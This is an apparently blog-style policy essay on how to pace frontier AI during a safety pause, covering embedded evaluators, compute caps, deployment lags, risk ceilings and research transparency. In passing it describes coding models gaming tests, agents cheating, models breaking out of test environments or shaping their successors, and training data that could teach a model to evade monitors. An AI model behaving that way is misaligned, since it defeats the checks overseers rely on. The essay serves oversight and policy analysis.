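A safety case for a stronger AI researcher could argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or that it is very unlikely to try. The first argument is easier to test, since people can play the part of a misaligned AI and see what they can do. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable and have more access. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, relying mainly on isolation and monitoring during training and more on alignment once a model is in wider use.

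How strong the evidence must be should depend on the job the model will do. A model that writes practice attacks for testing monitors needs a much weaker case than one that designs the tests for its successor. The case for using a model should also list the findings that would make the managers withdraw permission.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed similar gates for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each agreed level of capability. The first gate would focus on whether they can reliably monitor the model. Starting there is sensible because much of the other evidence depends on monitoring.

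The proposed measure of capability looks less convincing. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Pachocki admits the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published.

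### Embedded evaluators

A company that writes its own safety case also controls most of the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early attempt at an outside check on such a case. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and gave METR the full report and other material. The reviewers still had to assume that the company answered their questions in good faith.

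Evaluators embedded in a company, with roughly the access of an employee, can check more for themselves. Amodei wants them to report incidents, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Access to training matters because the company may have accidentally trained a model to pass a test.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had begun working under these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share design details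 when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff have no access to the team's work.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

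METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access, whose evaluators would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without permission.

The right to criticise redactions is valuable, but it doesn't let the public judge the evidence. Readers still have to decide whether to trust METR, as they do with its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

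Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up. He wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. That may be difficult, since METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. During a pause, six evaluators could achieve more by concentrating on the few results that support moving to more capable AI.

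### Pressure to approve

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator. Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that could replace them or give them less access next time. Anthropic requires them to hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, which helps but doesn't solve this problem. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

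METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful during a pause, because employees may notice shortcuts that official reports leave out. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to choose the evaluators and let them block a move to a stronger model. METR can only investigate and publish, so Anthropic still makes the final decision. According to TheZvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but because the companies would run it, it could face the same pressure.

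A company's own staff face pressure too, since a rival may be catching up while they investigate a warning sign. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would make caution less of a disadvantage for any one company.

The managers should also decide what counts as a failure before they see any results. In the invented example, a model that passes one test and fails another has a 52.5% chance of being misaligned, much higher than before testing. With the pause running out, managers who hadn't defined failure in advance would be tempted to call that result mixed and carry on.

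## Which capability work can continue

A pause on every improvement in AI would also block some that help safety research. AI systems that are more capable researchers are usually more dangerous too, but some changes could improve their research while leaving the danger about the same. In the earlier example, doubling every model's speed at no extra risk cut the risk of a one-year pause from 3% to 0.6%.

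### Training data for alignment research

Kwa guesses that training data made specifically for alignment research might double a model's speed while keeping it aligned. The data could include well-designed experiments, expert reviews of flawed papers, and practice problems with a planted fault for the model to find. Training on these should make the model better at the work needed during the pause without making it better at, say, breaking into computers.

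Some of the gain would spill over into general capability, because much alignment research is ordinary machine learning. A model that learns to debug a training run, or to notice that an experiment lacks a control group, can do the same on a project that makes AI more powerful. The managers could measure how much spills over by testing the model on both kinds of research before and after the extra training. The data would be well worth using if the model's speed doubled on safety tasks and rose by a tenth on capability tasks. If both speeds doubled, the company would have a much better capability researcher, and only its own promise would keep it from using the model that way.

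The model could also learn about its own safeguards from the data. Thousands of examples of monitors catching sabotage contain a lot of information about how to get past those monitors. The managers could leave that topic out of the data, but the model would then be less helpful with monitoring.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to make its models better aligned. Kwa has the slightly different goal of making models good at alignment research. A well-behaved model isn't necessarily good at that research, so a pause needs both kinds of work.

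### Architectures that keep reasoning readable

A model that reasons in text has to express its thinking one word or part of a word at a time. A model that uses what researchers call "neuralese" instead passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Each step can then carry far more information, but people can't read it. Kwa hopes someone will find an architecture, or basic network design, that keeps most of the benefits of neuralese while still letting people monitor the model's reasoning.

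Such an architecture would help with everything a model does, so a company could use it for safety research during the pause and for a much stronger commercial model afterwards. Searching for one is also a problem, because researchers would have to train models with many new designs and see which performed best. Some of the best might be unreadable, and the company would then know how to build those too.

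The case for searching anyway is that companies may adopt less readable designs if nobody offers them a good alternative. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said, for METR's Frontier Risk Report, that they didn't use architectures that let models think in neuralese. OpenAI has since released Astra, whose looped design moves some of the reasoning out of the text.

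Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now assesses how safe it is and how easy it is to monitor, according to Mathur. This is a sensible check, and an outside evaluator could do it during a pause. But it happens after the discovery, when the company already knows what it would give up by not using the advance.

### A stronger model for safety work only

Kwa also suggests that a company could train a more capable model and use it only for safety research. This would increase the danger as well as the speed of the research, so the managers would need the kind of evidence that justifies any move to a stronger AI researcher. The benefit is that safety research would get help that capability research didn't.

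A pause that lets a company train a more powerful model but not sell it is hard to maintain. The company learns from the training run how to build a model of that strength, and its staff will remember the method even if the model is deleted. The company could train other models on the model's answers, and thieves could steal the model itself. The company would also have a finished product, possibly worth billions, that it had agreed not to sell.

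Anthropic has adopted something similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. As described, the wait applies only to capability work, so the new model could presumably do safety research in the meantime.

A rule that treats safety work differently needs someone to decide which work counts as safety. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from its proposed limits on using new models, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit.

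### Why safety and capability research are hard to separate

Companies know much more about their own research than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project also expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so even a perfectly informed regulator would struggle to separate the two.

Some coding models learn to pass the tests attached to a programming task without solving it, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. A team might try to stop this cheating by building a grader that catches it and retraining the model with that grader.

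Building graders that reward only real solutions is both safety research and capability research. A model that has learned that cheating is rewarded may cheat in more dangerous ways later, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Training with these graders also teaches the model to program better, and customers will pay more for a model that does what they asked.

The regulator needs to know how much a project adds to safety and how much it adds to capabilities, though possibly nobody will know that until the company uses the result in a frontier model. An inspector can't identify the team's motive from the work, because the code and experiments would be the same whatever the motive was. Asking whether the company would have done the project anyway doesn't help either, because it probably would have, even if the project makes the model safer.

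Banning all mixed research would stop much of the most useful safety work, but if the regulator allowed anything labelled as safety, companies could rename their capability teams. Under the bluntest kind of pause, companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The regulator then doesn't have to judge which research to allow, but no computing power is left for safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve a share for safety under such a pause, and admits that this would make the pause more complicated.

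### Making companies publish their safety research

The group's solution is for auditors to check whether a company has published its research, which is much easier than checking whether it is really about safety. Frontier AI companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on published safety research, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger inspired the idea. It would work roughly like this:

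1. The government sets the minimum at about 5%, low enough that the result would be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Companies publish the results of everything they run on that share. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers who want to keep more secret appeal to outside auditors, who decide case by case. The auditors can see the full records and have instructions to make sure that any progress on capabilities gets published.
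4. The government adjusts the rules until the work produces safety progress without too much capability progress. It then raises the minimum to about 25%.

The percentages are tentative suggestions. The group wants companies and the government to try a minimum of 5–20% right away, partly because someone still has to work out in detail what companies should publish.

Publication takes away most of the reward for disguising capability work as safety research. Suppose a company uses $10 million of computing power from its safety share to find a faster training method, which would earn it an extra $50 million if the method stayed secret. If publication gives all its rivals the method at the same time, customers have no new reason to choose this company, and most of the $50 million disappears. Outsiders can also see that the "safety" paper is about faster training, and complain.

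This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the company has to use the computing power for published research anyway. A capability project therefore displaces only safety work, which the company may not value much. The company could still choose projects that help its own products slightly more than anyone else's, such as methods that suit its chips. One commenter on *AI 2040* makes a similar point about the advantage of being first to use a discovery. Publication makes cheating much less profitable, but it doesn't make companies want to do good safety research. Auditors, or the nonprofits that receive donated computing power, would have to supply some of that motivation.

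Publication has a benefit beyond enforcement, because every developer can use the published safety methods. Amodei already hopes that the research companies publish voluntarily will have this effect.

Honest safety research would also advance capabilities. When it modelled its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that companies spent 25% of their computing power on published safety research and 5% on capabilities. It also assumed that a fifth of the safety share effectively went to capabilities, doubling that effort from 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured the real figure. If it were half, the effective effort on capabilities would be 17.5%, more than three times the official limit. That possibility is a good reason to start at 5% and see what happens.

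The biggest drawback is that published safety research may be less useful. A company that has to publish everything won't want to use its best algorithms or its production code in the experiments. Its researchers might test a new monitoring method on an older, simpler model and never find out whether it works on the one the company runs. A method that relies on written reasoning, for example, could work on an ordinary model but fail on one like Astra. Exceptions to the publication requirement make realistic experiments possible, but each one also gives companies a way to hide capability work. The auditors would also have to exempt some safety tests, because future models could learn to pass any test that appears in their training data.

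One version of the group's proposal would ban companies from doing safety research outside the published share. This would stop them from describing secret capability work as safety research. It would also stop safety teams from running confidential experiments on the newest models, which seems too great a loss in a pause whose main purpose is safety research.

### Letting auditors judge confidential research

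The AI Futures Project considers another approach competitive with its own. Companies would still have to spend a minimum share on safety research, but they could keep the research confidential. Outside auditors would check that it was about safety and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability insights from it in its frontier models. The minimum share would depend on the estimated gains.

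This lets researchers experiment on the real production model without giving their methods to rivals. However, the auditors have to make the judgement that publication avoids. In the coding example, they would need to estimate how much the new grader would improve the company's next model. They could ask the company to train two small models, one with the grader and one without, and compare how well the models program. But the effect might be quite different in a frontier model, and the company could predict that much better than the auditors could.

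If auditors found a large spill-over and the regulator lowered the minimum safety share in response, the company should have to use the freed computing power to serve customers. If it could use that power for capability work, it would benefit from both the spill-over and the penalty.

Confidential research is probably better if the auditors are very good and have the same access as employees. With weaker auditors, publication is safer because thousands of outsiders can look for mistakes. A pause could start with publication as the default, then allow more confidential work on the newest models as the auditors gain experience.

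### Publishing almost everything

*AI 2040* goes much further and proposes "total research transparency" as part of a deal between the United States and China. Frontier developers would immediately publish nearly all their AI research, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. They would withhold the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on partly trained models. To make weights harder to smuggle out, data could leave those centres at no more than about one megabyte per second. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take almost 12 days. A public log would also record the transfer.

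Under total transparency, governments wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research in advance. They could see what everyone was working on and negotiate bans on anything that looked too dangerous. Companies would also have less reason to pursue risky ideas. At the moment, a company might study neuralese because it suspects its rivals are doing so. Under total transparency, it could check, and it would have to share any breakthrough of its own immediately.

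The AI Futures Project thinks total transparency makes more sense in an international deal than for the United States alone, because the United States would be giving its methods to China and getting nothing in return. This disadvantage is smaller if Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. For a US-only pause, the group recommends publishing only safety research.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supports total transparency because of her experience with METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered for misalignment. It could ask companies whether they used neuralese, but it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail and see what turned up. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see everything. When the team could talk to more people, those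 people raised many points it hadn't considered. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

She also expects rules to be much easier to enforce. Many AI companies have said they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since that could teach the models to hide things. "Too much" is vague, and several companies have trained on this reasoning by accident. If everyone could see the training, researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and motive to look for violations, could point them out as they happened.

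Cotra's experience is strong evidence that evaluators need to be able to ask open-ended questions, but weaker evidence that the public needs the same access. The METR staff now embedded at Anthropic can explore much more freely, although they still can't see how the models are designed. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. She expects the world to settle for outside auditing, which is METR's own business, and thinks it can achieve a lot. But she warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

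### Objections to total transparency

Regulators can recognize a dangerous advance and still disagree about what to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example from the scenario it critiques. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. The economic value would be huge, but developers' safety cases rely on testing a model before release, and this model would keep changing afterwards. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban.

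The critic objects that this isn't a procedure, because it leaves the decision to whoever has more bargaining power, while international agreements usually limit how countries settle their disputes. One of the scenario's authors replies that they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency would be a big improvement even if countries had to handle each case as it came up. That is probably true once a deal exists. But the critic is right that governments will be reluctant to sign a deal without knowing how it would settle disputes, and a pause of a year or two is too short for months of argument over each discovery.

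Another critic doubts that publication would discourage capability research at all. Most of the advances behind today's AI came from researchers who published them, including the Google team that introduced the transformer, the design that modern language models use. Researchers may value prestige as much as secrecy. This is a good objection for academics, who would still have good reason to publish a new algorithm, but it is less convincing for the leading companies, which now guard their methods closely because so much money depends on them.

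Total transparency could discourage some safety research. A company that has to publish every experiment may avoid looking for misbehaviour in its models, because the results would embarrass it. Confidential auditing has an advantage here. Companies could also publish papers too vague to reproduce, so auditors would still have to compare the papers with the original records.

The most important objection for a temporary pause is that published methods cannot be taken back. A government can cancel a 5% safety minimum after a bad year, but any capability advances companies published that year will still be available to everyone when the pause ends.

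## Rules that hold capabilities back

Because safety research is hard to separate from capability research, a government may prefer to limit something it can count, such as chips or months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for the United States. The first stops all work on better frontier models, the second caps the computing power companies can spend on that work, the third keeps new models out of AI research for some months, and the fourth limits the risk each company may create. The group suggested starting with the simplest rule and moving to harder ones as the government learned how to run them.

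### A full freeze

Under a full freeze, companies can use their computing power only to serve customers, and any chips they can't use for that stand idle. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a full freeze with almost no preparation, but recommends it only as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

Auditors inside the companies would check how the companies use their chips. This would be fairly easy because every training run would break the rule, so the auditors wouldn't need to determine a run's purpose. A large run also needs thousands of chips for weeks and a team of engineers, any of whom could report it.

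A freeze would hold capabilities back more than the other rules would, but capabilities would still rise slowly. For example, if engineers halved the cost of running an existing model, it could work on each problem for twice as long at the same price, which often produces better answers.

A company could keep stockpiling training data during the freeze by having a friendly customer generate it with the company's models, which would formally count as serving customers.

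Because a freeze also stops safety experiments, it suits the first weeks of a pause much better than a year meant for research.

### A cap on computing power

The AI Futures Project's second rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In November, two members of the group proposed directly limiting the share used for capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how a company's use of its chips might change.

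| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To check this, the company logs every job it runs, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person responsible. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability work. An independent auditor verifies the report. The plan recommends that false figures carry legal liability, for instance by requiring the company to include the totals in its financial disclosures.

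Any work that improves capabilities counts against the cap, even if it also improves safety. The grader that catches cheating in coding tasks would count in full. This makes it harder to disguise capability research, because a safety purpose doesn't exempt a project. But useful safety projects that also improve capabilities would have to compete with pure capability work for the same small share, and companies would probably drop many of them. A separate minimum for safety research doesn't fully solve this if the mixed projects still count as capability work.

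Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress once AI does most AI research. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

A rule that takes away more than three-quarters of the computing power a company spends on capabilities would set the company back by only a year, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this point to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than people expect.

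Suppose a company's total computing power doubles every six months. Cutting the share it uses for capabilities research to a quarter of its previous level sets that research back two doublings, or one year. After that year, the computing power for capabilities research is back to its old level and keeps growing as fast as before.

The AI Futures Project's main objection to a constant cap, which the example also shows, is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The company's one-year delay falls near the start, and it then goes through the most dangerous period at close to its old pace. A regulator could tighten the cap as models became more capable, but would have to do it when companies had the most to lose.

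Companies could also weaken a percentage cap by buying more chips. A company that doubled its computing power could do twice as much capability research and still report a 15% share. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, though it would favour small developers over large ones.

A company could also get around the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and send back the best results. The chips running the model would appear to be serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

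In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about chips the auditors never see and capability work that companies classify as something else. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because employees under pressure can talk themselves into a generous reading of the rules. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging would be reliable under that pressure, but they claim stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

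If an audit could miss 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, and one under a 5% cap might be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allows. A strict cap therefore needs much more accurate auditing than a loose one.

The cap has one political advantage over a freeze on spending, because companies can earn money from the chips they take away from research. In the example, they would have to use almost three times as much computing power to serve customers, and would probably cut prices to find enough demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, sees wider use of AI as a goal in itself. It would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff towards serving customers and building new applications.

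### A waiting period for new models

A waiting period limits which AI systems can help with AI research. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. It could still sell newer models to customers.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a shorter wait as part of his principles for legislation. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland, who quotes the proposal in full, welcomed the idea but wants a longer period.

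Amodei wants a line somewhere between two extremes of using AI to develop AI. At one extreme, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make chips do mathematics more efficiently, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model could build its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it.

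The wait before a company may use its newest model for research slows progress less than its length suggests, because the company can still use the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research goes twice as fast with the newest model as with people alone, and 1.6 times as fast with the previous one. During a three-month wait, the company gets 4.8 months' worth of human research done instead of 6. Once it may use the new model, it can make up the missing 1.2 months' worth in about 18 days.

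Now suppose the previous model speeds research up fivefold and the newest tenfold. The company gets 15 months' worth of research during the wait instead of 30, then needs another month and a half to make up the difference. The same rule delays progress more when each new model is a bigger improvement over the last.

One of the best features of a waiting period is that it has its largest effect when progress is fastest and probably most dangerous, whereas a cap works mostly near the start. People who doubt that AI research will ever speed up much can also easily accept a waiting period, because if they are right, companies lose very little by using slightly older models.

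The wait also makes it harder for a misaligned model to train the next one to share its aims, because the misaligned model would first have to behave well through two or three months of testing and public use.

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The group measures the first by the arrival of an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and the second by the arrival of one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

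The model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The figures are medians of wide distributions. They depend on when AI research would otherwise become fully automated and how much AI systems speed up that research before then, and people disagree widely about both. The estimates are good evidence that 60 to 90 days is too short to solve alignment, but a government can't reliably use them to predict whether it would gain one month or six.

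Amodei's own wording would probably produce a shorter delay than the estimate, because it covers only models with *significantly* greater capabilities. A company could split one large advance into ten small updates and argue that none of them has to wait. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each update with the last model that completed the waiting period, rather than with the previous update.

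A company could also train an old model on a newer model's answers and keep the old model's name. The old model would gain some of the newer model's abilities while still appearing old enough for research. Regulators should therefore treat such training as creating a new model.

Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research. This is hard because the same coding agent might fix a billing page and then speed up the training software. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could manage this with some practice. Dean and Larsen suggest using the same computing records that support a cap.

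Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait shows why outside checks matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies for the safety exemption. Auditors with access to the records could check the dates, but they would still have to judge research that mixes safety and capabilities. A wait without a safety exemption would be easier to enforce, but it would also keep the best models away from safety researchers.

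### Combining a cap with a waiting period

In August, the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either a cap on AI R&D compute or a deployment lag. Three months later, two of its members preferred both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean call caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds.

They combine the rules because a cap slows companies immediately and a wait has longer-term benefits. This fits the two invented examples, in which the cap sets a company back a year near the start and the wait sets it back more as models improve faster. They also consider a version of the wait in which the government picks a level of capability and forbids companies to use any model above it for AI research, however old the model is. That would limit automated research more firmly, but companies could not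 use a stronger model for it until the government raised the level.

If politicians will accept only one of the rules, elifland and romeo would push for whichever is much more feasible, which seems sensible. The choice between the rules matters less than whether the government can enforce either.

### A ceiling on risk

A cap applies equally to careful and reckless companies. The AI Futures Project's fourth rule would instead limit the danger each company creates and let the company decide how to stay below the limit.

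The government would appoint several outside assessors with roughly the same access as employees. Each would review a company's plans for the coming period and estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company. A company whose average was above the ceiling could postpone a training run, use a weaker model or add monitoring. The assessors would have to make their estimates in advance, since nobody could correct a mistake after human extinction.

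The group gives an example with illustrative numbers. It assumes 18 months between Automated Coder and an AI that beats top experts, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at full speed. A ceiling could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, the 40% risk averages roughly 1% a month for each.

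The arithmetic works only if the ceiling hardly slows anyone down. If each company runs a 1% risk each month and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one takeover after *n* months is

1 − 0.99³ⁿ

which reaches 40% after about 17 months.

| Time to the more capable AI | Total risk at 1% a month per company | Monthly limit for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 1.41% |
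| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 24 months | 52% | 0.71% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |

So 1% a month is a fair round figure for 18 months. But the ceiling is meant to slow companies down when speed is dangerous. If they used up a year of the American lead and took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to average 0.57% a month.

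A monthly ceiling on risk therefore needs a limit on total risk as well. Otherwise a company could take longer, use its whole allowance every month and leave the world little safer. The limit per company should also fall as more companies reach the frontier. A fourth company running the same risk would raise the total risk over 18 months from 42% to 52%.

These totals would be lower if the companies' failures were linked, as they might be if all three used similar training methods. If the three could only fail together, a monthly risk of 1% would add up to about 17% over 18 months. An assessor who looks at one company at a time can't see this, so someone also has to estimate the risk for the whole industry.

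Even the lower figure, a risk of 1% a month, is very high. It amounts to about 11% a year, more than twice Kwa's guess for his most dangerous model. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group still expects 1% a month to be extremely hard to achieve, because AI systems would be changing so fast. A company might need to show in advance what it would do if a training run produced a far more capable model than expected, and prove that its managers would follow the plan.

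Companies would game this rule by persuading assessors to lower their estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.6% and 2.3%, for an average of 1.1%. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 2% instead, which nobody could prove wrong, the average drops to 1% and the work can go ahead.

Assessors could also disagree about what counts as a takeover. One might say it has happened once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres, and another only once more than a billion people are dead. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before that second threshold. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers an early threshold, but it thinks one may be harder to agree on and would still be somewhat vague.

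### Whether to rely on safety cases now

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. Such a ceiling would depend on safety cases: a company that could show a stronger model was safe could proceed and use it for safety research. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor would have to withdraw that model, whereas a cap would only leave the company with less computing power.

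The ceiling would also give companies a reason to agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's assessed risk. A compute cap gives them no such reason, and a company that can use only 15% of its chips for capability research may be even more eager to use the most efficient methods, including ones that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

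Amodei wants a similar rule, under which the government would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Evan Hubinger would also rather block companies' internal use of models, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments, than move their computing power elsewhere.

By 1 December, the AI Futures Project was arguing against relying on this approach for now. Lifland says the group disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is compared with compute caps, and cites the group's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. This is at most a partial reversal, since the August proposal had praised only a competent version of the approach and warned that a poor one could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

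Several of the problems the group listed in August remain serious. The ceiling depends on reliable numerical estimates of risk, which METR's existing assessments of AI companies don't provide. It also covers only near-term risk, so a company could keep this month's risk low without doing any of the long-term alignment research it will need for much stronger models. If thieves or rivals can copy an American model, training it may also increase dangers elsewhere that an assessment of the company leaves out.

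A hostile government could also misuse the ceiling. Officials who disliked one company could pressure the assessors to find it too risky, and the company would struggle to prove that the assessors were biased. A percentage cap applies to everyone equally, so favouritism is easier to notice.

Companies may be unable to get the evidence needed to show that risk is very low. The essay *ai companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* considers a target of 0.25% existential risk. Even after some very optimistic assumptions, a company would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't, in order to lower its estimate of the risk from about 3% to 0.25%.

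Passing the invented test in the earlier example, which 95% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones pass, favors alignment by only about 3 to 1. Passing two independent tests of this strength would raise that to about 10 to 1, which still isn't enough, and passing three would raise it to about 32 to 1. Truly independent tests are hard to find, so a company could easily believe that its model was probably safe and still be unable to show that it was *very* probably safe.

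There is a strong argument against making a numerical risk ceiling the main way to slow AI down in 2027. If the regulator demanded strong proof that a model's risk was below the ceiling, companies might fail to provide it for years, and the rule would become a long pause that few politicians had voted for. If it accepted weak proof, the rule would hardly slow anyone down. A cap on capabilities would at least delay development somewhat while nobody knows how dangerous the models are.

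That argument is much weaker against letting a regulator block a particular model. An assessor can see that a model keeps breaking out of its test environment without knowing whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. Lifland also wants the government to have this power. He expects contested judgements and many other problems, but thinks companies are even less likely than the government to weigh the risks of their own products fairly.

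The two sides could therefore agree on more than their essays suggest. A government could cap every company's capability research by default, block models that show clear signs of danger, and loosen the cap for a company with an unusually good safety case. If assessors couldn't decide, the company would stay under the cap.

Any of these arrangements needs reliable records of computing power. Larsen and Dean point out that a company could follow a safety rule on most of its chips and ignore it on others that it didn't report. Setting up those records before the argument over safety cases is settled would help whichever side wins.

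### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

On the day Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a different approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*: limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

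Unlike most rules for a pause, this rule would hold back even perfectly aligned AI. Altman and Brockman argue that people might still be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. A pause based on that argument would last until people could understand and direct the stronger systems, or decided they no longer needed to, even if researchers solved alignment sooner.

The essay also contains OpenAI's proposal for safety gates at successive levels of capability. This proposal resembles Amodei's plan, and he has welcomed OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, as a step towards a common yardstick.

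Perplexity is a poor measure of how much smarter than people an AI is. If a model gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance on average, its perplexity is about 10, and a better model scores lower. But people are bad at guessing the exact next word, so no point on the scale corresponds to human intelligence. A company could also make its model more capable through reinforcement learning without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's plan would therefore have to rely mostly on its other tests.

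Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limit can't hold capabilities back until companies fill in those details.

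### A law or an agreement between companies

Amodei would put his limits into law, while OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on shared standards and gives governments no specific role. An agreement could start sooner than a law and adapt more quickly. But a company that doubted its rivals were complying would be tempted to cheat first. OpenAI complains that it already makes costly safety decisions without knowing what other companies do.

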